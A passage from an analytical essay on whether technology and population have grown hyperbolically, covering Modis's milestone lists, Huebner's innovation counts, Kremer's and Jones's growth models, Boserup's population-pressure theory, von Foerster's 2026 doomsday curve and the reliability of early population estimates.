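The apparent rate rises 256-fold and exactly fits 2/(2000 − t), which is Korotayev's hyperbola with a different end date. A writer who used the same method in 1600 would have found that progress was about to become infinite.

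Dividing by population doesn't reveal the mistake. World population also grew roughly hyperbolically towards a date in the 2020s, so any list with logarithmic spacing will appear to have a fairly steady number of events per person-year. Between the second and ninth rows of the invented list, the gaps become 128 times shorter in calendar years but only about four times shorter in person-years, using Kremer's population figures. The steady rate in Modis's milestones could therefore appear even if neither population nor technology had any effect on invention.

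Modis's method makes this problem worse. He chose periods of logarithmically increasing length so that each would contain one milestone, which pushes the milestones towards even logarithmic spacing. He defends the choice by saying it became obvious after he plotted the 302 dates in other ways. The original dates may well have clustered in this pattern, but that could be because their compilers were covering billions of years on a page or two.

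Korotayev's main argument for taking the pattern seriously is that Modis and Panov worked independently. They had no sources in common, and Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both lists. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, with little overlap.

This agreement shows that the curve doesn't depend on one person's taste or a mistake in one reference book, but it could still come from a habit both compilers shared. Both wrote around 2000 and summarised billions of years in fewer than thirty entries, ending near the present. If the curve came from the events themselves, we would expect the lists to agree on which events mattered. Instead, they contain different events with the same spacing, as we would expect under the selection argument.

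Some of the acceleration is surely real, because a steady pace would require an implausible number of omissions. If milestones had always come every 50 years, as they did in the first half of the twentieth century, Modis would have left out about 120 of them between agriculture and writing. Archaeologists could suggest pottery, the plough and copper smelting, but hardly 120 changes on the scale of electricity or the transistor. However, the lists can't show how much of the acceleration is real, or whether it was hyperbolic.

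The blogger left open how much of the pattern comes from selection and how much from population, but guessed that population was still the main influence in historical times. Settling the question requires counts large enough that the compiler doesn't have to choose one event per era.

### Counting thousands of inventions

Dong, Li and colleagues (2016), in *How does technology and population progress relate?*, assembled a series of major advances in science and technology over the past 10,000 years. They found that neither population nor its growth rate has a stable linear relationship with the growth of science and technology. The relationship is linear only within shorter periods, separated by several turning points. The rate of progress per person has repeatedly risen and fallen. Its latest rise began around the middle of the sixteenth century and peaked in the early twentieth, and it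 has declined since.

Dong and colleagues also used Granger causality tests to check whether technology and population help to predict each other. They found that both the growth of science and technology and their accumulated stock help to predict population growth. They inferred that progress depends on the achievements of earlier generations as well as on the number of people alive. But this result is about technology's effect on population, and it would also appear in a Malthusian economy where better farming feeds more people but old knowledge doesn't help anyone invent.

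Huebner defines the innovation rate as the number of important developments per year divided by world population. He took his developments from *The History of Science and Technology*, a chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. It lists 8,583 events, of which he used the 7,198 since the end of the Middle Ages. Each event counts once, whatever its importance. The smooth curve he fitted to the results peaks in 1873, at about 16 developments a year per billion people.

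Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, reports that by the early 2000s the rate had fallen to seven developments a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. The total number of developments a year was still rising. Multiplying the rates by world population gives about 21 in 1873 and 45 in the early 2000s, so the yearly total roughly doubled while population grew almost fivefold.

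Huebner found a similar pattern in patents that the United States granted to its own residents, which peaked per head in 1916. He chose this measure because much of the world's population growth was in poor countries that contributed few inventions, which could make a worldwide average fall even if inventors in rich countries were as productive as ever.

Huebner's explanation is that technology resembles a tree whose trunk and main branches people have already discovered, leaving the twigs and leaves. He estimated from the fitted curve that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit and would reach 95% in 2038. He also projected that innovation per head would fall to the highest level of the Dark Ages by 2024, but Modis later counted a milestone comparable to the Internet around that time. Huebner mentioned another possible explanation, that people were reaching the limits of the human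 brain, and named AI as one invention that might raise the rate again.

Critics objected to both of Huebner's measures. Kurzweil told Adler that the list of events was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. The criticism is fair, but it applies even more to Kurzweil's own charts, which use far fewer events. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, suggested tracking capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation. He said some had grown exponentially and others had not.

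John Smart, who ran a foundation that studied accelerating change, argued that chroniclers overlook much of modern progress because it happens inside existing products. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey 2005) gives Smart's example of the Ford Model T and the Toyota Prius, which are both cars but contain very different technologies. Huebner replied that an innovation chroniclers don't notice is probably minor. That doesn't really answer the objection, because thousands of small improvements can add up to a large one. Huebner also thought the count overstated modern progress, because it includes 37 separate events for space shuttle missions, most of which he considered marginal improvements on the first.

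Smart also pointed out that newer patent figures had weakened the evidence of decline. American patents per head had fallen to half their peak by 1985, but had recovered to 75% of the peak in 1999 and, according to Smart, 95% a few years later. The series no longer looks like one side of a bell curve, whether because inventors became more productive or because patents became easier to get.

In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, Modis (2005) argued that the share of the world's people who produce innovations was falling. If so, the rate per person could fall without any innovator becoming less productive. Some evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that an index of innovation per head correlates with one that divides Bunch and Hellemans's events only by the population of developed countries. The per-head index also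 has a correlation of 0.85 with an index from Isaac Asimov's chronology of science, although different chroniclers could have overlooked the same innovations.

How researchers combine sources also matters. *Inventive processes in nature* gives another series of innovations per billion people, taking the earlier points from a timeline of inventions and the last two from patents, assuming that 2% of patent applications lead to real use. If the true share were 4%, the last two points would be twice as high.

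The largest count comes from *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to search English Wikipedia for technological innovations and record where and when each first worked. Removing duplicates and inventions that never worked left 54,079 innovations up to 1999. The paper found that innovations per person had risen enormously worldwide over the very long run. In the United States, the rate rose steadily for more than two centuries, including the decades when Huebner's patent rate was falling. In Britain it stagnated after the First Industrial Revolution, and in Germany and France it fell after the Second World War.

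These counts agree better about earlier centuries. Huebner's rate more than doubled between 1600 and 1873, Dong and colleagues also found a rise then, and Buera and colleagues found exceptionally high rates in Britain during and after the First Industrial Revolution. So innovation accelerated more than population growth would explain if inventions per person had stayed constant. Better records of later inventions may account for part of the rise, but the counts don't support the constant rate that the 2006 blog post found in Modis's milestones.

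For the twentieth century, the difference may come partly from the kind of reference work. A printed chronology has limited pages, and its editors have to leave room for every period, so their count can't easily grow as fast as invention. Wikipedia has no such limit, but its volunteers probably write more about recent technology than about forgotten tools from 1850. Buera and colleagues checked their data against patents for 1970 to 1999 and found that countries with more innovations per person on Wikipedia also had more patent applications per person. This supports Wikipedia as a reasonable guide to which countries were inventive in those decades, but doesn't establish whether an entry from 1990 represents as much progress as one from 1890.

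## How could population growth make technology accelerate?

In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones gives an imaginary example of how population growth can speed up technology. A small population takes 1,000 years to find a new idea. That idea eventually supports a larger population, which finds the next one in 800 years.

### Kremer's model

Kremer expressed this circle in a few equations. Total output Y depends on the level of technology A, the number of people N and the amount of land T:

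Y = A × N^α × T^(1−α)

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to extra workers. Land is fixed, so we can choose units in which T is 1 and ignore it. Dividing by N gives income per person, y:

y = A / N^(1−α)

If α is two-thirds, doubling the population on the same land raises output by 59% and cuts income per person by 21%.

Population grows when income is above a subsistence level, ȳ, and shrinks when income is below it. In the simplest version of the model, this happens instantly, so income always equals ȳ. Rearranging the formula for income then gives the population that a given technology can support:

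N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α at two-thirds, this is the cube rule.

The remaining equation describes invention. Each person adds to technology in proportion to the level it has already reached:

dA/dt = δ × N × A

Here δ is the proportion by which one person raises technology in a year. Kremer includes A because he assumes that better technology helps people invent as much as it helps them produce goods. Dividing both sides by A shows that technology's growth rate is δN.

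By the population formula, N grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as A. Therefore:

growth rate of N = δN / (1−α)

Population's growth rate is proportional to population, so population grows hyperbolically. It follows the equation dN/dt = N²/C from the discussion of the person-year clock, with C equal to (1−α)/δ. If C has the value used there and α is two-thirds, each billion people raise technology by about 0.17% a year.

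Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same curve in 1960 without an economic theory to explain it. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) credits Kremer with a convincing explanation of why population followed that curve.

The acceleration depends on larger populations inventing faster. If technology grew at a constant rate regardless of the number of people, both technology and population would grow exponentially.

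A disaster that lowers the number of people the land can feed also slows invention. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, points out that growth then returns to roughly the pace it had when the population was last that small. In the earlier worked example, a fall from 400 million people to 200 million would set the world back 500 years.

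Collins and two colleagues added evolution to the model. Larger populations have more mutations, including some that make people more inventive, so a population recovers faster from each successive disaster. But once the population starts growing rapidly, that growth accounts for nearly all further acceleration.

### How the model lets incomes rise

In reality, population takes time to respond to income. Under the cube rule, income stays constant only if population grows three times as fast as technology. As technology speeds up, population can keep pace only if people are somewhat better off, so income gradually rises.

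Eventually technology grows too fast for population to keep pace. In Kremer's figures, world population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, which would be too slow to keep up with technology growing by more than about 0.7% a year. Kremer also assumes that above a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer, so population growth falls while income per person grows faster. The model therefore produces both the long Malthusian period and its end, although the fall in births comes from an assumption about families rather than from the theory of invention.

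Richer people may be more inventive, for example because they are better educated. If so, adding people without improving technology could reduce invention by making everyone poorer. If α is two-thirds, total invention would fall only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. Kremer uses this effect to explain why some populous but poor countries, such as China and India, produced little new technology. The effect does not change the long-run prediction, because population in a Malthusian economy grows only after technology improves, so income stays about the same.

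### A general equation for invention

The simple model has two convenient but doubtful features. Twice as many people make exactly twice as much progress, and twice as much technology makes each of them exactly twice as productive at inventing. A more general equation, which Jones proposed and Kremer adopted, allows other possibilities:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

- dA/dt is the amount by which technology rises in a year.
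- R is research input, the effective amount of work spent on finding new ideas. In Kremer's model it is simply the population.
- δ is a constant that measures how productive research is for reasons outside the equation, such as institutions.
- λ (lambda) measures the returns to research input. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the year's progress, and if λ is 0.5, doubling R raises it by only 41%.
- φ (phi) measures knowledge feedback, the effect of existing technology on further discovery.

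People working on the same problem may duplicate each other's work, which would put λ below 1. But a larger population also allows more specialisation and more contact between researchers, which could put λ above 1.

If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones. If φ is 0, the same effort always adds the same amount to A. If φ is negative, the same effort adds less as A grows, perhaps because people have already made the easy discoveries.

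Dividing the equation by A gives technology's growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, so a constant research input produces slower and slower growth. This can happen even if earlier discoveries help researchers. With φ at 0.5, quadrupling A doubles the amount researchers add each year but halves the growth rate, because a given percentage increase now requires adding four times as much.

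### If research input stays constant

Holding R constant lets us see how technology grows by itself. Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year. The table shows how long A's first three doublings take.

| φ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59 years | 41 years | 29 years |
| 1 | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years |
| 0.5 | 83 years | 117 years | 166 years |

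Technological progress is inherently faster than exponential only if φ is above 1. In the first row, technology becomes infinite after 200 years with no increase in the number of researchers. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if φ is below 1, the growth rate falls over time, though technology keeps improving.

The model discussed earlier, in which technology drives its own growth and population follows, has a φ of about 4. Kremer calculates that each doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, but its growth rate had not risen nearly that much.

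He rejects every φ above 1 for a similar reason. Such a φ would make the growth rate rise by larger and larger amounts. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, so it should have risen by more than 1.5 percentage points during the twentieth, but it didn't.

This argument assumes that φ never changed, but φ could have been high for most of history and fallen recently. Kremer finds a recent fall implausible, because systematic science should have made one discovery more likely to lead to another. But Jones sees no reason why research should become easier or harder at a smooth rate as ideas accumulate. Some discoveries might open up a whole field, while progress in another field might stall for decades, as it has in cutting the travel time from New York to San Francisco. The modern record is therefore stronger evidence against a φ above 1 today than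 against one in the distant past.

### If research input grows steadily

Now suppose that R grows at a constant rate n and φ is below 1. In the formula for the growth rate of A, the numerator grows by λn a year. The denominator grows by 1−φ times the growth rate of A. Technology grows steadily when these are equal:

growth rate of A = λn / (1−φ)

If technology grows faster than this, the denominator outpaces the numerator and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, growth speeds up. So technology ends up growing at this rate wherever it starts.

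With λ at 1, φ at 0.5 and research input R growing by 1% a year, technology A grows by 2% a year. Over 70 years, R doubles and A quadruples. The square root of A therefore doubles too, which cancels out the extra research, so population growth drives technology at a constant exponential rate.

*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) introduced this version of the theory, now called semi-endogenous growth. Progress comes from research within the economy, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the theory usually takes as given. Jones was responding to models such as Romer's, in which φ is 1 and more researchers mean permanently faster growth. Jones reported that the number of researchers in five leading economies rose more than eightfold from 1950 to 1993, yet American growth stayed close to its average of 1.8% a year since 1870.

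In semi-endogenous theory, a one-off increase in research speeds up growth only temporarily. In the example, if the number of researchers suddenly doubled and then kept growing by 1% a year, technology would eventually be four times as advanced as it would have been otherwise, but its growth rate would return to 2% a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology's growth rate would fall to 1% after one century and 0.5% after three centuries.

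Research input can grow faster than population for a while, as more people get an education or become researchers. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) attributes only about 20% of American economic growth since 1950 to population growth. The theory still implies that population growth determines the pace of growth in the long run, because the share of people who do research can't exceed 100%.

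Any theory of steady exponential growth needs something that increases in proportion to its own size. In Romer's model this is technology, which requires φ to be exactly 1, while in semi-endogenous theory it is population. Jones finds the population assumption easier to believe, because twice as many people naturally have about twice as many children, and there is no similar reason for φ to be exactly 1.

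In practice, a φ slightly below 1 would be hard to tell from 1. Jones accepts that the evidence doesn't necessarily rule out 0.95. At that value, with constant research input, each doubling of technology would reduce its growth rate by only about 3%.

Other economists kept φ at 1 but assumed that a larger population makes more kinds of product. The number of researchers working on each product then stays the same, so technology can grow exponentially whether or not population grows. Jones (1998) shows in *Growth* that this works only if the number of products rises in exact proportion to population. If the number of products rises more slowly, progress accelerates as population grows. If it rises faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth.

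### If population depends on technology

In a Malthusian economy, research input depends on technology, because better technology feeds more potential inventors. Suppose R is proportional to A^θ, where θ (theta) is 1/(1−α), or 3 under the cube rule. Substituting this into the general equation gives:

dA/dt = constant × A^(φ + λθ)

This equation has the same form as the one with constant research input, but with φ + λθ in place of φ. Growth is therefore superexponential if φ + λθ is above 1, exponential if it equals 1, and slowing if it is below 1. Technology can accelerate even if φ is well below 1.

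For example, suppose λ is 1 and φ is −1, so that each doubling of technology halves the amount that a given research effort adds to it. Because technology is also twice as high, that amount is only a quarter as much in proportional terms. But the doubling also supports eight times as many people. Eight times the effort at a quarter of the productivity doubles the growth rate, so each doubling of technology takes half as long as the last, even though growth per person-year falls by three-quarters each time.

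Population growth doesn't always make up for discoveries getting harder. Suppose φ is 0 and λ is only 0.25 because people mostly duplicate each other's inventions. Eight times as many people then make only 1.7 times as much progress. Each doubling of technology lowers its growth rate by 16%, even though population keeps rising.

Jones describes the condition as a race between new ideas and the limited supply of land. Under the cube rule, when population doubles, technology has to improve by 26% to keep income from falling. In the example with φ at −1, doubling the population eventually raises technology by 41%, so income would rise. In the example with λ at 0.25, technology improves by only 19%, so income would fall.

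Population data from before 1800 aren't enough to determine λ and φ separately. In Kremer's general model, population's growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power λ − (1−α)(1−φ), and he estimates from his regressions that this power is roughly 1. If α is two-thirds, λ and φ could both be 1, but λ could also be 2 with φ at −2, or 0 with φ at 4. In the last case, the number of people would have no effect on the rate of technological progress.

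To choose between these combinations, Kremer used modern growth rates. If technology grows by 2% a year in the long run and population grows by 1%, then λ is 1.2 and φ is 0.4. These values depend heavily on the 2% figure. If technology grew by 1% instead, λ would be 1.5 and φ would be −0.5. A lower rate is plausible because Jones found that temporary forces have raised modern growth. His rough estimate of φ for the modern American economy is −2, assuming λ is 1. Those values would put a Malthusian economy exactly on the border between acceleration and slowdown.

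Population-driven growth can also be superexponential without being hyperbolic. In a model by the economist Ronald Lee, which Jones describes, technology's growth rate depends on the logarithm of population. Each doubling of population therefore adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of doubling it. Technology and population still accelerate, but they don't reach infinity in finite time.

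### Population pressure instead of more inventors

A larger population might also encourage invention by making food scarce. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that changes in farming come from within farming communities as well as from outside. She concluded that these communities are unlikely to change their methods unless population growth puts them under pressure.

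Curry and Koczberski explain that as more people share a fixed area of land, they farm it more intensively and adopt new techniques to get more food from it. This takes more work for each unit of food, so they have little reason to change while land is plentiful.

Some of this is not technological progress in Kremer's sense. In his production formula, extra workers raise output per hectare and lower output per worker even when the level of technology, A, stays the same. A farming community that produces more food only by working harder is responding to population growth without raising A.

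In Kremer's model, population grows because technology has improved, whereas Boserup treats population growth as "the autonomous factor", according to the economist Nicholas Kaldor's foreword to her book, quoted by the Agricultural Policy Analysis Center. Population pressure therefore doesn't explain acceleration by itself. If pressure leads to just enough new technology to keep income constant, and α is two-thirds, a population that grew by 1% a year would raise technology by about 0.33% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Technology's growth rate would rise only if the population's growth rate did.

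Lee's model adds Malthus's theory, so that the new technology in turn makes population grow. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, likewise calls Kremer's model a synthesis of Malthus and Boserup. But Kremer's model doesn't rely on population pressure, since a larger population would invent more even if nobody were short of food.

Boserup's theory and Kremer's model have different implications for two isolated regions with equally good land and equally dense populations, one ten times as large as the other. People in both are under the same population pressure, so Boserup's theory gives no reason for the larger region to progress faster. In Kremer's model, the larger region's technology should initially grow ten times as fast. This is why Kremer looks at regions that rising seas cut off from one another.

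The theories also disagree about what happens when people become richer. If people invent because they are short of food, they should invent less as their incomes rise. Kremer objects that incomes and the pace of invention have risen together. This objection is strongest for the past two centuries, since incomes rose little before then. It is weaker against Boserup's original claim, which was about early farming rather than industrial research.

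Other evidence can't easily distinguish the two theories. If a plague killed half the population, both would predict slower progress, because there would be less population pressure and fewer inventors. Showing that people innovated most when food was scarce wouldn't be enough either, because a model built on Malthusian principles can produce the same pattern. Lemmen (2011), in *Malthusian assumptions, Boserupian response in models of the transitions to agriculture*, built such a model of the origins of farming and found that innovation was still greatest when population pressure was highest.

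### What each reading predicts

The table assumes that a constant share of people do research. In the last column, population grows only as far as technology allows.

| Reading | Constant population | Steadily growing population | Technology-limited population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology drives itself (φ above 1) | Accelerates | Accelerates | Accelerates |
| Each person raises technology by a fixed percentage (φ = 1, λ = 1) | Grows exponentially | Accelerates, with a growth rate proportional to population | Accelerates |
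| Proportional progress gets harder (φ below 1) | Slows down | Settles at λn/(1−φ) a year | Accelerates if φ + λθ is above 1 |
| Population pressure drives invention | Little progress once people have adapted | Roughly keeps pace with population | Accelerates if crowding itself spurs invention, as in Lee's model |

Every reading can produce acceleration in the last column, which describes most of history before 1800. Jones notes, for example, that Kremer's evidence fits a φ below 1 as well as a φ of 1. The constant population in the first column would distinguish the readings best, but the world's population has not stayed constant for long enough to test them. The modern period is closer to the middle column. Technology has grown steadily even though the number of researchers has risen, which favors a φ below 1.

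## Does the long record of population and output follow one accelerating curve?

If technology has always set the size of the population, and each person-year has always raised technology by the same proportion, then world population should follow a single hyperbola from prehistory until families began to shrink. Strong enough feedback from technology to its own growth could produce the same hyperbola, so finding one wouldn't show what drives progress. But if no single hyperbola fits the record, technology's growth per person-year must have changed, and the simple version of Kremer's model can't be the whole explanation.

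### The doomsday curve

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted the best-known hyperbola in 1960. They reasoned that animals which can't communicate have to compete for food, so their growth slows as they become more crowded. People can cooperate, and a large enough coalition might act like a single player in a game against nature. The three therefore assumed that population's growth rate rises with some power of population, and estimated the power from 24 figures for world population since the time of Christ. Their formula is:

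N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbola from the discussion of the person-year clock, with C equal to 179 billion person-years. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7%.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, so the paper set doomsday for that day. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke and notes that the paper's margin of error is five and a half years either way.

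Von Foerster and his colleagues thought the date was fairly robust. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, and Napoleon to within 30. Run backward, the formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from the 125,000 in Kremer's series. It also puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so it can't hold for all of the past.

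Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, finds that the formula worked until the 1990s. At first, population even exceeded its predictions. The formula gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, whereas the table in De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, has 4.1 billion. For the middle of 2023, the formula gives more than 50 billion, over six times the true figure. By the end of 2025, Shendruk notes, population should have been doubling every six months. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion in October 2026, when many governments were worrying about too few births.

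Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The 1960 paper did discuss smaller families, but as something society would have to bring about through a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold down the birth rate. Javier Birchenall's 2026 retrospective in *Science* credits the paper with an innovative model and some successful predictions before it eventually failed. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Rocha objects that this takes the forecast too literally. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says it was a tongue-in-cheek argument for curbing population growth before the planet's limits did.

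The failure of von Foerster's curve since the 1990s is weak evidence about whether it fits earlier history. Kremer's model also predicts that population stops following the curve once people become rich enough. The more serious limitation is that the 24 estimates cover only two thousand years, and most of the acceleration in that time came near the end.

### Kremer's regressions

Kremer took the test back to a million BC. He divided the record into 37 periods and compared population's growth rate in each with its size at the start. The best-fitting line was:

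growth rate per year = −0.002% + 0.524% × population in billions

The model predicts a line through zero, and the fitted line comes very close. Annual growth is about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The slope implies a C of 191 billion person-years, similar to von Foerster's. If the pace of technological progress had been unrelated to population, the slope should have been zero, but it is clearly positive, with a standard error of 0.026 percentage points. The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

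Kremer also gave more weight to longer periods, because a war or plague can dominate a fifty-year period but tends to average out over a millennium. The slope hardly changed, at 0.504, but the line then accounted for only 62% of the variation. The slopes were about 0.54 when he used only the periods after 200 BC, and between 0.50 and 0.82 in three other historical series.

In one of Kremer's checks, which used eleven periods of nearly equal length, about two centuries each, the slope rose to 1.11. He expected some increase, because population can grow a great deal in two centuries, so its size at the start understates the average population over the period.

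The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell, although population kept rising. Kremer found a break around 1960 in his unweighted regression. He found little sign of one in the weighted regression, but that regression gives short periods little influence, and his data ended in 1990. The break is now obvious, since population grew by about 1.1% a year between 2000 and 2023, whereas the fitted line implies nearly 4%.

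The regression reveals little about earlier times because the few periods after 1850 largely determine its slope. All the periods before 1800 started with fewer than a billion people, so they cluster in one corner of a graph of growth against population. Kremer acknowledges that fluctuations at the end of the sample drive the results of the unweighted regression.

He answers by averaging growth over very long periods. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until AD 1, and by 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. On these figures, growth accelerated long before industry, but more slowly than a hyperbola requires. Between the last two periods, the growth rate doubled while the average population rose about thirteenfold, from 21 million to 266 million. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is proportional to population, so it would also have risen about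 thirteenfold.

### Growth per person-year, period by period

The table below makes the same comparison over shorter periods. The population figures come from De Long, who took them from Kremer, and the averages assume that population changed evenly between the dates in De Long's table. The fourth column shows growth per person-year, as annual growth for each billion people alive. The output figures exclude De Long's extra allowance for new kinds of goods.

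| Period | Population growth per year | Average population (millions) | Population growth per year for each billion people | Output growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 0.028% | 11 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.12% | 107 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1–1000 | 0.044% | 203 | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.094% | 348 | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| 1500–1750 | 0.21% | 551 | 0.38% | 0.31% |
| 1750–1850 | 0.51% | 930 | 0.55% | 0.68% |
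| 1850–1900 | 0.61% | 1,369 | 0.44% | 1.5% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.87% | 1,960 | 0.45% | 1.9% |
| 1950–2000 | 1.8% | 4,164 | 0.44% | 3.9% |

If growth were hyperbolic, the fourth column would be constant. Instead, it falls by a factor of about twelve between the first row and the first millennium AD, then rises by a factor of two and a half by 1750–1850. It stays almost constant from 1850 to 2000, while population more than quintuples, and drops to about 0.15% after 2000. A single hyperbola therefore fits two or three centuries well but is a poor fit for the ten thousand years before them.

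Population growth did not speed up steadily either. It was faster in the last millennium BC than it was on average in either of the two periods that make up the next fifteen centuries. Disasters caused some of the later slowdown. In Kremer's figures, the Black Death killed a third of Europe's people, and China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million during the Mongol conquests.

The exact ratios depend on the assumed path of population and the estimates used. If population had grown at a steady rate throughout the first period, its average would have been higher and the ratio would be 1.5% instead of 2.6%. De Long's text gives 1.8 billion people for 1900, but his table gives 1.625 billion. Using the figure in the text would make growth per person-year about 0.55% before 1900 and 0.31% after, an apparent drop that comes entirely from that one number. But no such choice removes the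 large fall between the earliest periods and the first millennium AD.

One explanation for the fall is that each person-year really contributed less as technology advanced. Another is that much early population growth didn't come from invention. Kremer suggests that people were still settling new land and evolving biologically, which could have added to growth before 200 BC. The rise after AD 1000 fits the feedback explanation better, although it could also come from improved communication or institutions.

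Carter's figure of about ten billion per doubling is a number of people, while the table gives person-years: about 27 billion for a doubling in the first period, 317 billion in the first millennium AD and 158 billion after 1950. If people lived for about 20 years on average in the first two periods and 50 in the last, the three doublings would have involved very roughly 1.3 billion, 16 billion and 3 billion people. Ten billion is about right as an order of magnitude, and Carter claims no more than that.

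Carter suggests that the number comes from the human genome, which has roughly that many nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. In his account, a species needs about that many births to produce a particular useful change in one letter. Cultural progress would have taken over from biological evolution once it became equally fast, so it would have started with the same number of people per step. This doesn't explain why the number should have stayed the same afterward, when people were passing on know-how instead of mutations.

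Output growth stayed fairly close to population growth until 1850, then pulled ahead because incomes were rising too. It peaked at about 5% a year in the 1960s and had slowed to about 3.3% by the 1990s. The output figures before 1820 depend on the population figures. De Long noticed that from the early nineteenth century until the Second World War, each additional percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he used this relationship to infer earlier incomes from population growth. His method therefore automatically assigns high incomes to periods of fast population growth, and any mistake in the population figures affects output twice, once through the number of people and once through their inferred income.

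### How historians arrived at the early figures

Most of the figures before 1900 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). For dates after 200 BC, they added up other scholars' regional estimates, which relied mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates, they had only archaeological and anthropological evidence. For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer used figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960, which depend on an assumed number of hunter-gatherers per square kilometre.

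De Long observes that the published series mostly agree closely, but warns that this doesn't make them correct. Some estimates differ widely. One for about 5000 BC is eight times as high as the others. For 4000 BC, Deevey estimates 86.5 million people, while McEvedy and Jones estimate 7 million.

The two sources disagree about whether population growth sped up or slowed down during early farming. According to McEvedy and Jones, population grew by about 0.011% a year between 8000 and 4000 BC and by 0.080% between 4000 BC and AD 1, so the growth rate rose about sevenfold. According to Deevey, it grew by 0.070% a year in the earlier period and 0.011% in the later one, so the rate fell to about a sixth. Yet Kremer's regression gives practically the same slope for both series, 0.524 and 0.522. Since such different ancient estimates barely change the slope, it must come mostly from the modern data.

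Estimates for the Roman period vary too. McEvedy and Jones put world population in AD 1 at 170 million, while the midpoint of the demographer John Durand's range is 300 million. Durand's midpoints imply growth of 0.003% a year over the next thousand years, one-fourteenth of the rate in the table.

Kremer argues that errors of this kind should weaken his result. If historians underestimate population at some date, they will overestimate how fast it grew afterward. Low populations will then appear to grow quickly, whereas his model predicts that they grow slowly. He adds that McEvedy and Jones seem to have expected population to jump after a major innovation and then level off, so they had no reason to invent a smooth acceleration.

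These are good reasons to think the acceleration isn't just a mistake, but growth per person-year is still hard to measure. The same kind of error would exaggerate growth per person-year in the earliest periods, where it looks highest. Kremer mentions that some scholars put population in 10,000 BC at 10 million instead of 4 million. If population grew steadily from then until 1000 BC, the higher figure would lower growth per person-year from 1.5% to about 0.7% for each billion people. The fall before AD 1 could therefore be much smaller than it looks in the table.

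Genetics provides a separate check on estimates of early population. Small populations lose genetic variation, so geneticists can use the differences between living people's DNA to estimate how many ancestors they had. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) replaced Deevey's figures with two newer estimates. Genetic evidence suggested about 10,000 people two million years ago, and another estimate, which the geneticists accepted, was about half a million between 1 million and 500,000 BC.

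Deevey's figures imply that growth rose tenfold between the first and last parts of the Stone Age, from 0.0003% to 0.003% a year. With Hanson's replacements, growth stays at about 0.0003% a year from two million BC until 10,000 BC. The geneticists concluded that they couldn't reject exponential growth over that period. This doesn't show that growth was exponential, since the rate could have varied widely between three such distant points. But it removes the evidence that the growth rate was already rising before farming.

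Radiocarbon dating could help estimate population between the Stone Age and the first censuses. Archaeologists can count a region's dated remains from each century and use the totals as a rough index of its population. This index gives relative growth rather than the number of people. Archaeologists also need to correct for decay, because older remains are less likely to survive, so uncorrected totals make the population appear to have grown faster than it did.

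### One curve before 1700 and another after

Yakovenko used a newer population series, beginning in 10,000 BC, and found that no single hyperbola fits it. He describes most of the record with this equation:

growth rate of N = 1/T + N/C

The first term is a constant growth rate, and the second rises in proportion to population, as in Kremer's model. When population is small, the constant term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As population rises, the second term comes to dominate and growth becomes nearly hyperbolic.

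Yakovenko finds almost pure exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BC. T is 2,800 years in the body of his paper but 2,080 in the abstract, which correspond to growth of 0.036% and 0.048% a year. The second term began to matter after 3000 BC, and the two terms were equal by about 1191, when the population was about 390 million. One version of the equation, with C at 1,090 billion person-years, fits until about 1700. In that version, population would not have become infinite until 3130.

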